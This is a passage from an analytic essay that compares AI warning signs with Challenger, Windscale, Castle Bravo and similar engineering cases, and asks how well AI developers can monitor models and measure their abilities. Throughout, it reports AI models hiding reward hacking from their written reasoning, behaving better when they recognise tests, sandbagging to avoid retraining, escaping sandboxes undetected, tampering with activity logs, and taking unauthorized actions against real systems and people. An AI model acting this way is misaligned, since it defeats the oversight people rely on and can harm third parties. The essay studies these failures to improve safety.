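Sweden had installed those detectors to monitor a Swedish reactor, and they worked without Soviet permission. The dust also helped to identify its source, because a damaged reactor leaves a different mixture of elements than a bomb does.

### What AI developers can measure

AI developers can measure many things, and one of the most useful is the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that frontier models usually write out before they act. A monitor, often a second AI model, can read this text and raise an alarm.

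Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions for monitoring a model's written reasoning to work. The written reasoning has to exist and be necessary for hard tasks. People have to be able to read it. It has to reflect the computation that produced the answer. The monitor has to catch harmful behavior, and reading the reasoning has to catch more of it than watching the model's actions alone. Davies and Bearman propose an indicator for each condition, such as a readability score from 0 to 4. At least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind has reported on each indicator, but none of the three has reported on all five.

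AI systems can be tested for warning signs, but someone has to build the test first. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet. As Barkett and colleagues acknowledge, AI failures are also more diffuse than the erosion of an O-ring, which an engineer can inspect and measure, and the line between a worrying anomaly and normal behavior is often unclear.

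### A gauge that moved the wrong way

A precursor should also grow with the danger, but an experiment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how one can shrink instead. Models in training sometimes earn a high grade through shortcuts, without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Google examined a small training run, not part of any product, that had put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

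According to the passage that Cheng quotes, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

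If 26% more of those features means 26% more shortcuts, then there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of the original 100 and about 80 of the 126, so the number it did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. A supervisor who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have seen a slight improvement, and one who counted the words would have seen a large one. Fermi's count would have been just as misleading if it had slowed as the pile grew.

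This was one small run, and the remedy is fairly simple. Google gives the result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). But a developer has to keep following that rule, and even then reasoning can still become harder to monitor for other reasons.

One reason is that models can solve harder problems without writing out their working. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, gave several models math problems and let them write only the answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests.

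The institute had expected some deterioration. In May 2026, its researchers Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how oversight of AI might weaken. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

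### Machines that behave differently under test

The clearest difference from hardware is that an AI system's warnings depend on its cooperation. Developers judge a model's aims mainly by testing it, and models increasingly recognize tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release check in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of runs, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

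The 96% figure shows that a model considered the possibility of a test, but not that it believed it was in one or acted differently as a result. If a model suspected a test just as often in ordinary use, it would have no particular reason to behave worse there, and its test results should carry over. The results become misleading if the model can tell tests from ordinary use, and the 96% figure can't show whether it can, because it comes only from tests. A model that wrongly suspects a test may also do real damage because it believes nothing around it is real.

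Volkswagen's diesel cars had this problem. Their software recognized the standard emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements taken while driving the cars on ordinary roads. One model emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Although the software changed how the engine ran in the laboratory, researchers could still measure the exhaust on the road.

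The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in real use. That helps, but the monitor still relies on the model's behavior and has nothing like exhaust to measure separately. AISI also tested how well monitors work when they are given only a model's actions and not its reasoning. In the test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every attempt that needed the most complicated actions.

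### What a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much test awareness matters. Suppose that a new system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, that a safe system always passes the test, and that a dangerous one passes with probability *q*. The probability that a system is dangerous, given that it has passed, is

P(dangerous | pass) = 0.1*q* / (0.1*q* + 0.9)

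| Chance that a dangerous system passes | Probability of danger after a pass | Dangerous systems the test catches, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 90 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 50 |
| 90% | 9.1% | 10 |
| 100% | 10% | 0 |

A pressure test of a steel tank belongs near the top of the table because a badly cracked tank bursts whether or not inspectors are watching. A safety test of an AI system belongs near the bottom if a dangerous system would recognize most tests and behave well in them. Passing the test then lowers the probability of danger only from 10% to about 9%.

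More tests help only if they can catch different things. If a system had a 10% chance of being dangerous, and each of ten tests had an independent 10% chance of catching a dangerous system, passing all ten would lower the probability that it is dangerous to 3.7%. If a dangerous system that saw through one test would see through the other nine for the same reason, passing all ten would lower the probability only to about 9%.

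A failed test, by contrast, is conclusive evidence of danger in every row, since no safe system in this example ever fails. Real tests do produce false alarms, but test awareness still makes failures rarer without making them less informative, so a developer should take each one very seriously.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the general-release version of Mythos 5.2, a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. Someone with a 10% suspicion that a model cheats at Fable 5.2's rates would lower it to 6.8% after one clean run without the line, but only to 9.4% after one clean run with it. The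 study was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, ran into the same difficulty with early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, it saw so much test awareness that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo Research (2026) has also warned that test awareness could directly undermine the value of evidence from evaluations.

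### Signs that people saw and discounted

Engineers often failed to heed physical precursors. NASA explained away both the O-ring erosion and the foam strikes. Warning signs also failed to prevent a near-accident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, 25 years after a stuck valve there had foreshadowed Three Mile Island. Acid in the cooling water leaked through a crack and ate into the reactor's steel lid. From 1999, rust clogged the filters on the plant's air monitors so badly that staff had to change them every day or two instead of about once a month. Regulators wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the owner persuaded them to wait until February 2002. In March, workers found a hole in the lid about the size of a football, with only a steel lining roughly three-eighths of an inch thick still holding back the water.

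Precursors do not guarantee safety. But the hole was still there when someone finally looked, and ignoring it had not made it harder to see. The Rogers Commission likewise found the effect of cold on the O-rings in records that NASA already had. People have several chances to notice a physical sign, and someone else may notice it if the first people miss it.

AI developers can also discount warning signs. OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitoring. NASA's history of ignoring good evidence reduces its advantage over an AI developer, but a sole AI developer could have worse evidence and also ignore it.

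### Searching 481 million transcripts

AI is in one respect much easier to investigate than hardware, because a developer can keep a record of everything a model wrote and every action it took, and inspect it at any later time. The Columbia investigators, by contrast, had to search Texas for pieces of the shuttle.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how much this helps and where it falls short. After learning that models might have reached the real internet during cybersecurity tests, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases of unauthorized access to outside systems. In August, staff preparing material for outside reviewers found transcripts that the search had left out, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. A first scan of about 481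 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which a Claude model then reviewed. The review found the same four cases and no others as severe.

No shuttle engineer could have searched on that scale. Yet a complete record of the January incident went unread for about seven months because nobody had thought to look in that set. The search found all four known cases, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that it is reliable. By the same 95% standard that put the shuttle's risk at up to 12%, a method that catches only about half of such cases could also have found all four.

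A log can also mislead the person reading it. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed to be wrong because Fable 5.2's account of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions. Agents at OpenAI went further and, unlike failing hardware, tried to tamper with the records of their own activity, according to 凤凰网科技. Their written reasoning revealed the attempts, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that they had successfully altered the reasoning itself.

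### Running it again

Unlike with a shuttle, engineers can also copy an AI model exactly and put it back in the situation where it went wrong. AISI did this after an incident in its own tests in July 2026. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

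Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran the model in it repeatedly. As in the original incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Investigators could not have made a finding like this by studying wreckage.

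But the rerun is itself a test, and this time the people really were simulated. The researchers warn that a model's bad justifications can make its behavior in simulations harder to interpret, but they still recommend treating that behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure. Reruns also haven't settled why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or test awareness, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both expert teams had the logs, the models and as many reruns as they could pay for. The Comet investigators didn't have this problem, because a stronger fuselage would not hold merely because it was in a test tank.

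### Readings from inside the model

The best answer to this problem is interpretability, which means examining the network's internal activity instead of its words or actions. It is the closest thing AI has to X-raying a weld, and researchers have already used it to find things that the chain of thought did not show. In one case, it revealed that a Mythos model was recognizing tests and adjusting its behavior without mentioning either in its written reasoning, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*.

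Anthropic now uses such readings routinely. For each transcript in an audit, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect test awareness to a particular choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored that high, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even whether it made the behavior better or worse.

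The objection is fair. For now, interpretability can show that a test result is suspect but not what the right result would have been. A researcher who finds test awareness in 43% of transcripts cannot yet calculate how the model would behave without it, the way an engineer can calculate how much load a cracked weld will still bear. Interpretability could eventually provide a warning sign that does not depend on the model's cooperation, and a sole developer with time to spare should invest heavily in it.

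### The failures that people noticed

People who think AI gives plenty of warning can point to events in 2026. AISI (2026) discovered the July incident in its own tests, published a report within days and then investigated the causes. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of its evaluations of what models can do. OpenAI has said that a monitor reading its agents' written reasoning would probably have caught their July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had it been running.

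On October 9, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

This record is good evidence that current systems often fail visibly and that developers sometimes respond well. It is weaker evidence that developers will notice the next failure, because it includes only failures that someone noticed. Accident histories have a similar bias. Many of the recorded failures were also easy to recognize afterward, because the model had done something on a real computer that it should not have. A system that behaved well until it had a reason not to would leave no such evidence beforehand.

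Even so, AI does give some warning. In 2026 developers had warnings from written reasoning, failed tests, logs and internal readings. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehavior is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. But AI appears to give few warnings that are independent of the system's own behavior. Internal readings are the main exception, and they are still hard to interpret. The computing power used in training is another independent sign that people can measure accurately, but it shows how large a system is, not whether its aims are wrong.

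### Almost nothing drifts to Sweden

Outsiders have even less information. Davies and Bearman warn that, unless developers disclose the relevant measurements, models could gradually stop reasoning in readable text, with no external sign until monitoring failed. Reviewers generally see what the developer lets them see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, whereas Soviet officials had no veto over the detectors at Forsmark. Anthropic redacted nothing, the reviewers did not change their conclusions, and they expect future reviews to have different terms.

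When an AI system does affect the outside world, outsiders may not recognize the cause. In one case from Anthropic's October report, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable." When fallout reached Sweden, the Swedes worked out within a day that it came from a reactor somewhere to the southeast. The police had little chance of tracing the tip without the developer's logs, because a false tip from an AI system looks much like one from anyone else.

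Without rival developers, outsiders would depend even more on the sole developer's willingness to report what it found. While the developer kept a model inside its own buildings, outsiders might not find even a false tip.

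## Can a developer know what its AI system is able to do?

People outside a closed AI project would depend on its staff to describe the system, and the staff might not know everything it could do. Engineers on the earlier nuclear and space programs seldom had this problem. NASA's engineers knew that the shuttle's boosters produced thrust, and Windscale's knew that its reactors produced heat and plutonium. They asked mainly whether a machine with a known function would fail. An AI developer has to ask that too, but it also has to find out what its system can do, and the most alarming result may be a success, such as a model breaking into every network its testers build.

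### Abilities that nobody taught

OpenAI trained its 2020 model, GPT-3, only to predict text, yet the model could add. The full version, with 175 billion weights, got two-digit sums right every time and three-digit sums about 80% of the time. A version with 13 billion weights got two-digit sums right about half the time and three-digit sums less than 10% of the time. Anyone who had tested only the smaller version would have had little reason to expect the larger one to add so well.

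Some of these jumps come from the way people score the test, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, it gets a whole four-digit answer right with probability *p*⁴. As *p* rises from 50% to 75% to 95%, the score goes from 6% to 32% to 81%. Partial credit would have shown steady improvement.

Many dangerous tasks fail if any one step fails, which makes it harder to forecast when a model will be able to do them. Suppose a computer break-in takes 20 such steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete about 12% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete about 82%. Testers who counted only completed break-ins could see a model go from failing most attempts to completing most of them within one generation.

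### What a test can miss

Testers measure what a model does, which may be less than it can do. Drawing out its full ability, with better prompts, tools or further training, is called elicitation. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues at the University of Tokyo and Google added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems they gave an OpenAI model. Its score on one set rose from 18% to 79%. The model already had this ability when OpenAI finished training it, and people outside the company found out how to use it.

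Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques for improving already trained models in 2023. They estimated that most of these techniques improved results on the relevant test at least as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. So a developer that tests a model thoroughly with this year's techniques may still underestimate what people will do with it next year. This matters most if someone has stolen the model's weights and can apply each new technique to them.

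A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test along with a document saying that a score above 50% would lead to retraining that removed their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34%, compared with 99% when the document gave it a reason to do well. Because the researchers planted the document, the experiment shows that a model can sandbag but doesn't measure how often models do so in ordinary tests. Sandbagging would be hard to detect from scores alone, particularly if the model could also recognize a test.

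Further training is a partial remedy. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. They found that training the models further on a few good examples of the task often restored the ability in full, without the password. But someone has to be able to write those examples. People can do that for high school chemistry and perhaps for a competent cyberattack, but not for something no person yet knows how to do, so the method is weakest for the abilities that a frontier developer would most need to know about.

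### Tests that wear out

A test can become too easy to measure a model's ability, even when the model isn't deliberately underperforming. Once a model answers nearly every question correctly, its score gives only a lower bound on its ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the best model in 2020 scored 43.9%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

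MMLU lasted about five years, and its harder successors have not lasted as long. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a much harder set of math problems. OpenAI's o1 scored 2% on it, and o3, released a few months later, scored 25%, according to Hastings-Woodhouse. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) by the writer Benjamin Todd.

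Cybersecurity tests have become obsolete even faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Britain's AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. AISI needed five months to create it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his team had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer."

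AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The results therefore don't show what an ordinary customer of the developer could do to a well-guarded bank. Even so, a team of specialists had spent five months on a test that was too easy on the day they first used it. A sole developer would have one advantage here, since it could hold a model back until its testers had built a harder test.

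Forecasters did no better than test designers. Todd scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. In August 2025 he expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open math problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

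Most people correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output so far. Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress, as they did with self-driving cars in the 2010s. But the forecasts of AI's abilities were the furthest off, and a developer has to forecast a new model's abilities to decide how much testing it needs.

### Best days and worst days

A developer can also overestimate a model, because a high average score can hide occasional errors. If a model answers 97% of easy questions correctly on a single try and its mistakes are independent, it will answer all of five slightly altered versions of a question correctly only 86% of the time.

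Whether a model's best or worst performance matters more depends on who is using it. Suppose a model succeeds at some attack 5% of the time. In ten test runs there is a 60% chance that it never succeeds, so testers may well record that the model can't do it. A criminal who can try 100 times has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. A hospital that relies on the model needs it to be right every time. If a country's hospitals, banks and ministries all relied on a sole developer's model, its errors would affect all of them.

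### Why a safety margin needs a unit

When engineers are unsure of a load, they leave a margin. A cable that breaks under 30 tons and carries 10 has a safety factor of 3. The calculation works because both numbers are in tons and two tons are twice as heavy as one. To calculate a safety factor for an AI system, a developer would need to use the same scale to measure the system's ability and the level of ability at which it becomes dangerous.

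Test scores don't provide such a scale. Todd found that he had misread them in his own forecasts. When progress is steady on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, although it looks far smaller. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index that isn't capped at 100%, which is useful for comparing models and measuring how fast they improve. The best score on the index has risen almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, according to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. But nobody knows at what score a model could, say, bring down a power grid, so nobody can calculate how far below that point a given model is.

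### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a unit. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) recommends that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before the second stage of training. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to each fragment of text that actually comes next, then over *N* fragments

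loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_*N*)

and perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

OpenAI measures how well its models predict its own internal code, which it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open math problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next fragment of code rose from 37% to 47%. Few people would guess from that ten-point rise that the models had gone from writing passable emails to doing original mathematics.

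Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea a week later. Constantin notes that their post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to those that did not.

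Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but raised three objections to a limit based on loss. Loss does not measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward good answers. A developer can shift the loss figure by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. And a limit on the earlier stage would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

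Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them, support the first objection well:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Ranking these models by loss would put GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable by 12 points. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the considerable progress in between came from later stages of training.

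Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a developer could game such a limit. It could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite and it would appear very weak. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. They also worry that developers would keep discovering better training methods while under the limit, then make a sudden leap in capability if someone lifted or broke it. They still support the proposal if a third party enforces it, though they think other ways of slowing AI development would work better.

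Perplexity is a real unit of measurement and is useful for tracking the first stage of training, but it can't provide a safety margin because nobody knows what level of perplexity is dangerous.

### Twenty times past the threshold

Developers usually test often as a substitute for a margin. They space the tests by effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Hastings-Woodhouse reported in 2025 that OpenAI's framework called for new tests at every twofold increase, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Developers have considered these intervals reasonable but may not use them now, because companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026.

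Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 units of effective compute if people know how to draw out its full ability. The developer's testers don't know how yet. Better elicitation will later be worth a fivefold rise in compute, so today's methods won't reveal the danger until 500 units. The developer tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute. If one round of tests falls just short of 500 units, the model will pass, and the next round will come at just under 2,000, so the danger may go unnoticed until the model is at almost 20 times the threshold.

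The worst case would be 10 times the threshold with tests at every twofold rise, and 30 times with tests at every sixfold rise. Even constant testing would leave a factor of 5, because testing more often doesn't fix poor elicitation. If the 500-unit point is equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests on a logarithmic scale, the developer will typically notice at about 10 times the threshold.

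It is hard to tell how bad a twentyfold overshoot in compute would be. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss fell by about 11% for every tenfold rise in compute, so a twentyfold rise would lower it by about 14%. The loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 23% between GPT-3.5 and the models that solved open problems, so 14% might be a large step. The two figures are only roughly comparable, though, because they come from different kinds of text.

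Hastings-Woodhouse rightly recommends that a centralized project require staff to report an ability well before it reaches the level that would trigger a pause. The arithmetic suggests setting the two levels far enough apart that moving from one to the other would take much longer than the interval between tests. A sole developer could accept a wide gap more easily than today's companies can, because it would have no competitor close behind.

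### Castle Bravo and the burning atmosphere

The contrast between AI and older engineering is less sharp for bombs, because weapon designers also had to ask what their device could do. In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was about 15.

Part of the bomb's fuel was lithium, about 40% of it lithium-6 and the rest lithium-7. Neutrons turn lithium-6 into tritium, which then fuses. The designers assumed that lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing. But in the explosion, fast neutrons split it into tritium, helium and another neutron, which added both fuel and neutrons. Richard Rhodes writes in *Dark Sun* (1995) that the Los Alamos group that measured lithium's reactions used a technique that missed the lithium-7 reaction. Fallout reached inhabited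 islands and sickened all 23 men on a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

Some of the best physicists in the world failed to predict what their own device could do because their test could not detect the ability, a problem AI developers would recognize. But they were wrong by a factor of only 2.5, and one explosion was enough to reveal the reaction they had missed.

Los Alamos had dealt better with a much more frightening question, whether an atomic bomb could burn up the atmosphere. In 1942 Edward Teller had wondered whether a bomb could set off a chain of fusion reactions in the nitrogen of the air. Before testing the first bomb in 1945, physicists satisfied themselves that it could not. LA-602, a 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, sets out the calculation and extends it to much larger bombs. It compares the energy that fusing nitrogen would release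 each second with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation, because the reaction dies out if the losses are greater.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses, so the report assumes a rate near the highest that physics would allow. Even at that rate, energy would be lost faster than it was produced at every temperature, by a factor of about 1.6 in the worst case. This was a true safety factor because it compared two amounts of energy per second, but it was a slim margin with the whole atmosphere at risk. The report recommends further work because the experimental evidence was poor.

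The distinction between a limit and a best estimate is useful for AI. To rule out igniting the atmosphere, the physicists needed only a limit, so they could use the worst possible value for anything they did not know. For the Bravo test, they relied on a best estimate of the yield, which was wrong because they had overlooked a reaction. They could have set a limit there too, by assuming that all the lithium would react, and cleared a much larger area. They could set such limits because energy is conserved, so the weight and type of a bomb's fuel determine its maximum yield.

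### Is there a theory that could do this for AI?

The closest thing to a way of predicting what an AI system can do is the scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from the computing power and data used to train it. It works well. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted GPT-4's success on part of a coding test, so abilities are at least partly predictable. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that when scale was the main source of progress, regulators could estimate roughly what a new model could do from the resources that went into it.

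That period seems to be ending. More of the gains now come from later training, as Kaplan's table shows, and even the loss curve has steepened. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of improvements in training algorithms as early as 2027. Those improvements would make models more capable without adding chips that an inspector could count.

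Developers also can't tell from a predicted loss which abilities a model will have. When OpenAI published its curve, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for more than twenty years, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on it (quoted by Mowshowitz). An AI developer is therefore in a worse position than Bravo's designers, who had the right theory but got one number wrong. The developer has a good theory of loss, which is only loosely connected to the danger.

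LA-602's approach of assuming the worst might still work. Computing power limits how many calculations a model can make, but this limit is too loose to help because a little clever computation can achieve more than a lot of routine computation. The presumed difficulty of certain math problems was a more promising limit. People trusted the codes that protect the internet because nobody had found a fast way to break them, but AI models then found weaknesses in some of them.

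The remaining option is to assume that a model can do anything its connections physically allow, and to restrict the connections. A model on an isolated computer can't move money, however clever it is. But this works only if the isolation holds, and AI agents got out of their test environments several times in 2026. Even an isolated model can affect the world through people, who have to read its answers and act on some of them for it to be useful. This approach is sensible while a developer tests a new model, but the developer's sponsor would be unlikely to accept the restrictions permanently.

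### When only one organization measures

A monopoly would make some of this easier. Kaplan notes that each company measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare one company's figures directly with another's. A sole developer could compare every past model on a single scale. It could also spend more time on elicitation.

But a single project would lose the outsiders who find capabilities its own staff have missed. Outsiders, rather than OpenAI, discovered what "step by step" would do for OpenAI's model. Rivals and outside researchers try different prompts, tools and training methods, and when one of them gets a surprising result, everyone else can check whether their own models can do the same. A single project could have several internal teams work on elicitation, but they would probably have learned the same techniques from one another.

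Measurements would also be harder to trust if only one organization in the world trained frontier models, because there would be no other developer's results to compare them with. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden drop in OpenAI's loss is partly an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, and the company admits that its test contains only a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right. One way to investigate is to look at Anthropic's curve, because the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable even though the numbers aren't.

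In Todd's results, the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but their forecasts were still among the best, perhaps because they had seen models that the public hadn't. Under a monopoly, the project's leaders would be almost the only people with that knowledge, and they would have reasons to distort it. They might exaggerate the next model's abilities to a sponsor deciding on the budget, and understate them to an inspector deciding whether to allow the model.

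Scientists outside the United States also measured Bravo. Japanese scientists analyzed the ash from the fishing boat, and Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left Los Alamos, used their results to work out that much of the yield had come from splitting ordinary uranium, which the US government had kept secret. They learned this without seeing the bomb, but to find out what an AI model can do, outsiders would need to run it themselves, with its safeguards off and enough time to try methods its developer had not thought of.

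## Does fast, cheap iteration make AI easier to make safe than rockets and reactors?

An AI developer that misjudges its model can often replace the model within days, while rockets and reactors take far longer to fix. This speed is one of the best reasons to hope that an AI project would do better than the old state programs. How much it helps depends on what the developer learns between versions.

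### Months on the ground

NASA stopped flying astronauts after each of its three fatal spacecraft accidents.

| Accident | Next crewed flight | Gap | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 1 fire, January 27, 1967 | Apollo 7, October 11, 1968 | Almost 21 months | Quick-opening hatch, fewer flammable materials, less oxygen in the cabin on the launch pad |
| Challenger, January 28, 1986 | Discovery, September 29, 1988 | 32 months | New booster joints with a third O-ring and heaters |
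| Columbia, February 1, 2003 | Discovery, July 26, 2005 | Almost 30 months | No foam ramp at the front of the tank, and inspections of the shuttle in orbit |

Much of this time went into checking the repairs. Before Discovery flew in 1988, Thiokol fired five full-size boosters on the ground. Engineers deliberately put flaws in the joints of the last one. But some questions could only be answered by flying. On the first launch after the loss of Columbia, a large piece of foam came off a different part of the tank, one that NASA had decided not to change. The foam missed the shuttle, but NASA did not launch another shuttle for almost a year. Britain never restarted either of the Windscale piles.

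Lessons came slowly even when the shuttle was flying regularly. The O-ring that never sealed flew on April 29, 1985, and Thiokol did not take the joint apart until June 25, after NASA had launched another shuttle.

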